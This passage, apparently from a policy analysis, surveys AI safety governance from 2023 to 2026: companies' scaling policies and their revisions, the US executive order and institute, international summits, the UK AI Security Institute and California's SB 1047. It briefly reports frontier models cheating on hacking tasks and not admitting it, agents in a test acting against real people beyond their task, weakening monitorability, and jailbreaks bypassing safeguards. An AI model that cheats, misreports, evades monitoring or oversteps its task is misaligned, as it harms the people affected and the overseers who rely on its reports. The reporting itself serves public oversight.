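- **Governance, 49 per cent.** It got 75 per cent for having an executive responsible for the policy and 90 per cent for protecting staff who report breaches. An annual outside review earned 75 per cent, though the reviewers would check only whether Anthropic had followed procedure. It got zero for a management risk committee, because it had none.

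The study graded companies' written commitments against a demanding standard, so Anthropic's 34 per cent does not show whether it kept its promises. Anthropic got a perfect mark for its testing schedule, but it had admitted in October 2024 that it finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk.

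Other raters using different evidence rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and model documentation, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's text contained firmer commitments. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

### Looser frameworks in 2025

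Several companies loosened their safety frameworks in 2025. In its February draft, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards, but in the final version, published in August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller copies of its publications. It also weakened a promise to notify law enforcement immediately, saying instead that it "may" do so. The draft included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests when it came out in July. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version.

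Google DeepMind made similar changes in September. Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had been, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress, which it replaced with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to weigh competitors' risks when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's current framework omits the original's workstream for finding new categories of risk.

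Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may correct badly designed commitments, and that the companies' internal practices may not have changed. But xAI and Google DeepMind did not explain their revisions, so outsiders cannot tell.

Anthropic explained its changes, although some came at convenient moments. In May 2025 it first applied its third-level (ASL-3) safeguards, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. That same month it narrowed the matching security standard, dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders.

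### What Anthropic removed in 2026

Anthropic's pledge to pause was less firm than its reputation suggested, even before the company dropped it in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

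Yet the same 2024 version widened an escape clause. GovAI explains that Anthropic could at first loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI's researchers doubted Anthropic would ever have paused, but they also faulted it for letting people believe the pledge was binding.

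The 2026 revision removed several other things:

- **Security against states.** Anthropic had planned to protect its most capable future models from theft by state-level attackers. It now lists that standard as a recommendation for the whole industry.
- **Higher safety levels.** It used to specify safeguards for two levels beyond its current models, and now does so for one.
- **A research threshold.** Anthropic had promised to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10 it said that its newest model had not reached this point, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress.
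- **Radiological and nuclear weapons.** These disappeared from the list of risks without explanation.

In return, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. It also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals and promised to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable. GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first but later came to favor it, because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself and that other companies would use the revision as an excuse.

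In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends strong measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It adds that the situation it fears, in which careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen", which means Anthropic gave up its earlier promise before the promise had been tested.

Anthropic has met some of its softer goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, nearly three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic both set this goal and judged that it had met it.

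### Empty words or first drafts of law

After the February revision, Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything.

In most frameworks, executives keep the final say when keeping a promise would hurt the company. OpenAI's leadership can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, and Anthropic left the final decision to its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Several companies also measure their risk against what competitors do, so if one company lowers its standard, the others have room to lower theirs. Wang and colleagues add that a public commitment can create the impression of significant action when a company has changed nothing. That impression could do harm if it makes legislators feel that a law is less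 urgent.

The best defence of the frameworks is that they changed some behaviour. Anthropic says it built better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests because its policy required them before it could launch more capable models. The claim is self-serving, but the filters exist, no law required them, and some rivals have since built similar ones. The policy also gave staff who wanted better safeguards something to cite in internal arguments, which is probably the main way voluntary promises affect what companies do.

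There is stronger evidence that the frameworks also gave legislators something to copy. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework with thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. METR and the companies had already worked out this structure, including the tiers. The open letters of 2023 had called for a pause, so the credit for this design belongs mainly to people working with the companies.

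Copying the companies' approach has a drawback. Under SB 53 a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise as little as the law allows. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is also unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic now keeps two documents, a compliance framework for its legal duties and the Responsible Scaling Policy for everything else. This is a reasonable way to keep writing ambitious goals, but it puts them in the document that regulators are less likely to enforce.

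The pledges were worth having, mainly as prototypes. The public most expected them to make a company stop even when it would lose ground to competitors, and they were poor at that. No company's promise had been tested in that situation by the time Anthropic withdrew its own.

On November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive presented the company's voluntary steps alongside proposals for legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The pause, which Anthropic can end whenever it chooses, applies to general release, whereas the old pledge also covered training. It is still more than GovAI's researchers had expected of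 the company when the pledge was in force.

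## The US executive order and the US institute, 2023 to 2024

The companies' pledges gave the US government no right to check whether anyone kept them. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023) gave it a limited right to check, covering only the largest models. Most of the provisions on severe risks are in Section 4, on which RAND had advised.

### The duty to report

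Section 4.2 relies on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can supply the country's defence. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to use this power on any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The definition therefore covers loss of control of AI, which had long been the central worry of AI safety researchers.

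These companies had to report:

- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response.

Anyone with a large enough computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The Act gave the government the power to ask questions, and Section 4.2 went little further. Companies had to report the results of any tests they ran, but the section did not require them to run tests or let Commerce block the release of a model that did badly.

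The legal basis also forced Commerce to justify each question in terms of defence. In September 2024 it proposed making the reporting duty permanent in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register. It argued that makers of military equipment and signals intelligence devices would need to build such models into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and hard to steal. The argument is reasonable, but it is quite different from the fear of extinction that had made headlines the year before.

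### Which models counted

The Commerce Department could decide which models were big enough to report. Until it did, the order set interim thresholds for the computation used in training. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, or single calculations such as multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models need far less computation and could in principle help someone design a pathogen.

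The order covered a computing cluster if it could in theory do 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days, and the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds, or under 17 minutes. Clusters operate well below full speed in real training, so reaching the general threshold would take more like a month. The order therefore covered both large training runs and the few sites where a company could do one quickly.

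The EU's AI Act sets its own line at 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. Some examples show how the lines differ:

| Training run | Operations | Over the order's line? | Over the EU's line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, on Epoch AI's outside estimate | 2 × 10^25 | No, a fifth of it | Yes, double |
| A hypothetical general model | 8 × 10^25 | No | Yes, eight times |
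| A hypothetical general model | 3 × 10^26 | Yes, three times | Yes, thirty times |
| A hypothetical model trained mainly on protein sequences | 2 × 10^23 | Yes, double | No |

The order was meant for the next generation of models, so its threshold was deliberately set to exclude GPT-4. As late as September 2024, the Commerce Department wrote that the threshold "exceeds all or virtually all models in use".

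The next generation of models needed less computation than expected. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the order's general rule would not have covered them.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Leaving it out could have made the figure misleadingly low. Commerce's proposed definition of training also included this stage, so the comparison is fair.

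Kaplan's word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations, which the order would have covered. But he also estimated that newer training methods multiply the effect of a given amount of computation by about three. If so, a company could now build a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations with about 10^26, right at the threshold. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold comes to cover only the models that use the most computation, which may not include all of the strongest ones.

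The EU's lower threshold would have covered more of the 2026 models, though perhaps not all. Anthropic says many of them used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, but doesn't say how much less.

Two features of the American scheme would have softened the problem. First, the order required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. Second, the proposed rule used the computation threshold mainly to identify companies. A company planning even one run above 10^26 in the next six months would have had to notify Commerce, which would then have sent it questions. These had to cover test results for dual-use foundation models, which the rule defined by size and dangerous ability, with no minimum amount of computation. A company with one very large model would therefore probably have had to answer for its smaller ones too. But a company that kept every model below the threshold and owned no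 large cluster would not have had to report anything, however capable its models were.

### What agencies carried out

On October 30, 2024, a year after the signing, the White House announced in *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024) that agencies had completed every action due in the first year on schedule, "more than one hundred in all". This is the best available count for 2024, but the administration was reporting on its own performance.

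Independent checking covered only the early months. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) and two partner groups, split the order into 150 requirements. In January 2024 the White House announced that agencies had finished all the 90-day actions. Of the 21 requirements Stanford HAI found due by then, it could verify 11 as fully implemented and 8 as in progress, and could not confirm progress on the other two. The number completed was probably between 11 and 21, because Stanford HAI relied on public information and agencies sent some work, such as risk assessments of power grids and other infrastructure, to the Department of Homeland Security without publishing it. Stanford HAI last updated its line-by-line tracker in June 2024, so the tracker cannot be used to check the claim of more than one hundred completed actions.

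Some completed tasks were also small. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. Commerce did so in January 2024, which completed the task, but a proposed rule doesn't require companies to do anything. Many other tasks were to write a report, publish guidance or set up a committee.

Under the executive order, agencies had to adopt safeguards before using AI in ways that could affect people's rights or safety. The government hired more than 250 AI specialists. The White House science office wrote a framework asking companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who their customers were. From 2025, researchers with federal funding would have to buy only from companies that followed it. For people worried about engineered pandemics, this was among the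 executive order's most practical results, because it put a check at the point where a design becomes physical material, whichever AI model had helped with the design.

The White House's list also includes work based on earlier law, such as a regulation against discrimination in health care that implements a section of the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Rules like this are harder to credit to the order, but their legal basis would outlast it.

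### What Commerce collected

Commerce used its new power on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who wilfully refuses such a demand can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. According to the White House, companies told Commerce about their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters.

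The public knows little more about the companies' answers, because the Act treats them as confidential business information and Commerce published neither the number of companies that replied nor their test results. In September 2024, Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Since hardly any finished model exceeded them, the early answers must have mostly concerned future plans, clusters and models that the order did not strictly cover.

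The survey was also a one-off. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), an announcement by the Commerce office in charge, calls it a "pilot survey". The proposed rule would have replaced it with a routine:

1. Every quarter, a company emails the bureau to say whether it plans any large training run or cluster in the next six months.
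2. If it does, the bureau sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it.
4. A company with nothing new to report says so each quarter, and may stop after seven such quarters.

The Commerce Department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Even if 15 companies shared it, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time, which is trivial for companies of this size.

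Comments on the rule closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Commerce had not finalized it when Biden left office.

### The US institute

The Commerce Department set up the US institute under its own authority, not through the executive order, so a president could revoke the order without closing the institute. Vice President Harris announced the institute in Britain during the week of the Bletchley Park summit. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency that writes standards but does not regulate. The order gave NIST several jobs that the new institute took on, including guidance on testing dangerous models.

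This gave the institute modest protection, since a commerce secretary could still reorganise it and no statute named it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to give it a legal basis in July 2024, but Congress did not pass the bill that year. In October, Biden signed a national security memorandum that put the institute at the centre of the government's testing of advanced models. The White House called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter", but it was a presidential document that Biden's successor could withdraw.

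The institute was small. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in the 2024 budget, less than a tenth of the initial funding for Britain's taskforce. It still attracted people from the AI safety field, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the organisation from which METR grew. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked on the executive order at the White House.

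On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute would suggest safety improvements. Both companies signed voluntarily, and no other developer had signed by the end of the year.

The institute published two tests in 2024, both done with the UK institute. The first, in November, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers looked at its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and at its safeguards. When the American team tried publicly known tricks for getting around the safeguards, most worked. The second, in December, covered OpenAI's o1, which solved 45 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best of the earlier models tested.

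There is no good evidence that either test changed a release. Anthropic had put its model on sale in October and OpenAI had released o1 earlier in December, so in both cases the public report came after the release. The weakness in Claude's safeguards was familiar and shared by other companies' models, and it did not keep the model off the market. The testers also gave their findings to the companies privately, which may have led to small fixes that neither side announced. The institute had no power to order a delay. By December it had gained early access, some practice at testing under time pressure, and a working relationship with its British counterpart.

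### What insiders could claim, and the objection to it

By the end of 2024, insider strategies had achieved more in Washington than outsider strategies. The federal government had compelled AI developers to disclose safety information for the first time. It also had a testing body, staffed partly by people who had spent years working on these risks, with access to two of the leading companies' models before release. The evidence for insider influence is strongest for the reporting duty, where RAND's role is documented. It is weaker for the institute, which Britain's plans for its own institute may have prompted anyway.

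One objection is that all of this depended on one party's control of the White House. Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel the order, and the Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise. On the order's first anniversary, Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) reported these threats along with the view of Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who led the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that it made no sense to start from scratch. Two days after the election, the law firm Mintz warned clients in *Federal Agencies Take Action on AI One Year After AI Executive Order* (2024) that Trump "may well withdraw" the order.

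Insiders can reply that an executive order was the only practical option at the federal level, because Congress passed no law on the safety of advanced AI in 2023 or 2024.

That reply answers the charge that they should have waited for a statute, but it does less to explain why they were slow to strengthen what they had. Commerce waited more than seven months after its survey to propose a permanent rule. Trump could still have repealed a final rule, but his administration would normally have had to go through notice and public comment, which takes far longer than signing an order.

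The order's breadth was a further weakness. Reporting duties for a handful of companies might have appealed to Republicans worried about China or bioweapons, but Biden issued them in the same document as commitments on equity, labour and civil rights, and Republicans attacked the order in their platform for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". The breadth had also won the order support from unions and civil rights groups, so the safety advocates may not have been able to get a narrower one. But because the reporting duty was part of the broader order, Trump could revoke it on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, without having to argue against it.

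## The Bletchley Park summit, its successors and the UK institute

While American officials were writing the executive order, the British government concentrated on diplomacy. It hosted the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted successors. The declarations that governments signed at these summits are voluntary, so their value depends mostly on what governments built afterwards.

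### What governments signed

| Summit | Who signed | Severe risk in the text | What was to follow | What did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models | A research network and another summit | Both, plus a scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU; a second text had 27 and the EU, without China | Weapons and evading human oversight | A network of institutes; shared risk thresholds | The network, but no thresholds |
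| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China but not the US or UK | Little beyond praise for earlier summits | A summit in India | The summit |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80, including the US, UK and China | Mainly voluntary measures for trustworthy AI | A summit in Switzerland in 2027 | Still to come |

The strongest language is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the sources of risk. Researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems pursue what people want. Diplomats had seldom used the word before 2023, so its presence is fairly good evidence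 that people from the field, or officials who had listened to them, worked on the text. But the signatories did not define catastrophic harm or limit any model, and they left each country to regulate as it liked.

At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). A larger group signed a ministerial statement and aimed to work out when a model's abilities would pose severe risks and to develop shared thresholds before the Paris summit. China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not join this group. Governments still had no shared thresholds when they met in Paris, which left the companies that had made pledges in Seoul to write their own.

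France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and focused mostly on investment, jobs and the environment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. In the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, governments commended the two earlier summits' work on safety but added almost nothing about catastrophic harm.

The US and Britain both declined to sign the statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned European governments against regulating American companies heavily. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Critics suspected Britain of following Washington, which the prime minister's office denied. Britain's stated concern about national security fits its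 decision that same week to put the word "security" in the UK institute's name. But the government had also just published a plan for economic growth through AI and had reason to stay on good terms with Trump.

India's AI Impact Summit was mostly about spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries and attracting money for data centres. The US signed the summit's declaration this time, even though Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told delegates there that the US rejected global governance of AI. It could do both because the declaration required little of its signatories.

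Trump's return explains only part of the summits' shift from safety to investment. France had planned its agenda before the American election, and the organisers in Seoul had already made "innovation" and "inclusivity" priorities alongside safety. Because the host decides what a summit is about, advisers who had persuaded Sunak in 2023 had much less influence over hosts who wanted something else from the meeting.

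### The scientific report and the network

One of the Bletchley summit's less noticed results was a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, which ministers announced in a statement published by the UK Parliament. They chose Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Bengio had put pressure on governments from outside by signing the pause letter that March, and within eight months he was writing for them.

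The work became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, and Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, sent the final version to a committee of MPs on January 29, 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. About 100 experts contributed, and 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers. Bengio's team published a second full edition in February 2026. The US government had supported the first edition but did not back this one.

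The report makes no policy recommendations. This limits its effect, but it also helps explain why the report has survived, because governments can support it without committing to anything. It would be hard to find a law that exists because of it. Still, it gives officials in countries without their own testing bodies a common account of the evidence, which they did not have before Bletchley.

The network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US as chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name, and the UK took over coordination. The members continued to run joint tests and compare methods under the new name.

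Much of the practical cooperation is now bilateral. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute listed an agreement with its Australian counterpart on evaluation methods and sharing findings. In June, it listed a joint statement with Germany, which had signed the Seoul text on the network but was not one of the network's founding members.

### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments both signed the Bletchley declaration, and they held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Direct engagement on AI safety then stopped. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI, and AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes it as promising an end to a two-year freeze.

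Four days before the talks, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Axios the US was open to discussing "shared risks". Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and afterwards called the talks on trade and AI successful, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the AI part as a first dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry said the two sides had agreed on several points, on subjects such as tariffs and a trade council. About AI, the ministry disclosed only that the dialogue had taken place and that contact would continue. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)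 repeated Bessent's announcement of the dialogue in November.

The summits contributed little to the U.S.-China AI dialogue, which the two presidents started and finance and trade officials run. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes Bessent's stated aim in May of agreeing on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". The same writer had already asked whether Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, was restarting the conversation. Mythos is a more likely cause of the dialogue than the 2023 Bletchley Declaration.

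Bletchley may have helped a little by setting a precedent. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* places the declaration at the start of a series of steps that also includes joint UN resolutions and the nuclear agreement. The case that unofficial talks between experts helped is at least as strong. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) argues that the think tank's long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University explored issues before governments had settled their positions, though Brookings is describing its own work. Such a dialogue is a purely insider strategy.

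Linking AI to trade gives the talks a regular schedule, but it also exposes them to quarrels about tariffs. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broke down over unrelated issues. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that both countries signed a set of principles on emerging technologies at a G20 meeting in North Carolina shortly before the September talks, which suggests some common ground.

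### What the UK institute has done

The UK institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Ian Hogarth chaired from June 2023. According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, admitted to a House of Lords committee that the government's emphasis had moved towards safety after it published its AI white paper in March 2023. He described the taskforce, the institute and the summit as the main work since then.

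The institute's initial £100 million let it hire people who could have earned far more in industry. By 2025 it advertised a budget of about £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became its chief scientist. Jade Leung, a co-founder of GovAI, became its chief technology officer and later also advised the prime minister on AI. By September 2026 its director was Henry de Zoete, who had been Sunak's AI adviser. Few other insider efforts have given as many people from the field control of a comparable public budget.

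Access to models was harder to get. At Bletchley, leading companies agreed that governments would help test new models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, MPs found in a 2024 report that some developers had not let the institute do this, and asked the next government to name any that had refused. Access later improved. The institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 with its American counterpart in late 2024, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 frontier systems studied in two years, though not necessarily all before release.

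In that report, the time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. This was roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system tested still had some weakness. The institute works with companies on their safeguards, so it may deserve part of the credit, but the companies had their own reasons to improve them.

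On February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech or bias, breaking Sunak's promise that it would examine bias. This was a real loss for people worried about discrimination, but mainly a change of name for people worried about catastrophe, because the institute went on studying how AI systems might escape human control.

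That work dominates what it published in 2026:

- In May it published a report on how people might lose the ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems. It drew on 25 interviews with experts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*
- In July it disclosed that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.
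- In December it followed up the May report with results from its own tests before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, explains why this matters. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent will behave as intended, so they typically use one AI model to review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. If that stops working, more misbehaviour will go unnoticed. A company could have found out privately that its own models were becoming harder to monitor, but it would have had less reason to publish the finding.

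In August 2026 the AI Security Institute also reported an accident it had caused. AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute stopped its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that allowed it to resume most testing around the start of October. The episode counts against the institute's competence, but also in favour of public testing bodies, because the institute published what had happened and what it changed.

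MPs have found the institute less forthcoming. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet it for an inquiry. The committee says that it heard nothing definite for almost two months, and that the institute then offered a date when members would be away.

### The promised bill

Labour came to power in July 2024 having promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, its bill was to make the companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

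Ministers never introduced the bill. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay to a wish to stay in step with the Trump administration. Ministers later talked of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, then the subject of a bitter dispute between technology companies and the creative industries. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, confirmed in November that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

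The institute survived because it made few demands. It needed no act of parliament and did not force companies to do anything. No party had opposed its creation, so it avoided what Lewis had found to be a main danger for American agencies, which is that opponents of their creation later come to power. It was also useful to ministers who wanted expertise and international standing, whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

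Since July 2026 the institute has passed a second test by continuing to operate through a government reorganisation. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how Andy Burnham, after replacing Keir Starmer as prime minister, spread responsibility for technology across government. As part of this, he abolished the science and technology department that housed the institute, which prompted an urgent question in the House of Lords, according to *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026).

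The bill, by contrast, would have imposed duties on companies based mostly in the US, at a time when the US government was hostile to foreign regulation and the UK government wanted American investment. It also needed parliamentary time and a minister willing to take political risks for it. The institute's success may have made the bill seem less urgent, since ministers could point to tests that companies were already allowing. This is a plausible drawback of the insider approach, although no minister has publicly given it as a reason.

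Without the bill, the institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The MPs point out that this does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. They list ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of a power to halt a release. In October 2026 the government disclosed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". If the US government now has a say in what the institute can access, the institute's position is weaker than the number of tests suggests.

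In the same announcement, AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government proposed to look at reporting of AI incidents and near misses through a cybersecurity bill. Four days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

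### Theatre or foundations

Sceptics can make a strong case that the summits were for show. Governments promised shared risk thresholds and did not produce them. Each summit text after Seoul contained less about severe risk, and the US could sign the New Delhi text while rejecting the project the summits were supposed to serve. Most of the surviving institutions have dropped "safety" from their names.

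The case for the summits is that they give governments and companies a deadline. Before Bletchley, the British government pressed the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and the US chose the week of the summit to announce its institute. The companies' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit. The scientific report and the network would probably not exist in anything like their present form without Bletchley and Seoul.

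The UK institute is weaker evidence for the value of summits, although Sunak announced it days before the Bletchley Park summit. The taskforce that became the institute had funding before he announced the summit and a chair soon after, and it would probably have become permanent without the summit. The institute is better evidence of what insiders can achieve with a receptive prime minister and a large budget.

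The summits did build some institutions, but none of them can stop a company from doing anything. On November 30, 2026, Burnham asked nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He offered four principles but no commitment to new laws (Khan, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, 2026). The MPs want something firmer and have called for evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, which Britain could pursue when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027.

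## Laws passed in the EU and US states, 2024 to 2026

The EU and three American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models, while Britain's promised bill never appeared. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. California passed its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. All three state laws derive from an earlier California bill that failed.

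### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By the time it reached the governor, it applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan, follow it and publish a redacted copy;
- be able to shut down any model they controlled;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
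- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required companies renting out large amounts of computing power to check who their customers were. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* describes a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which the governor and legislature would have appointed.

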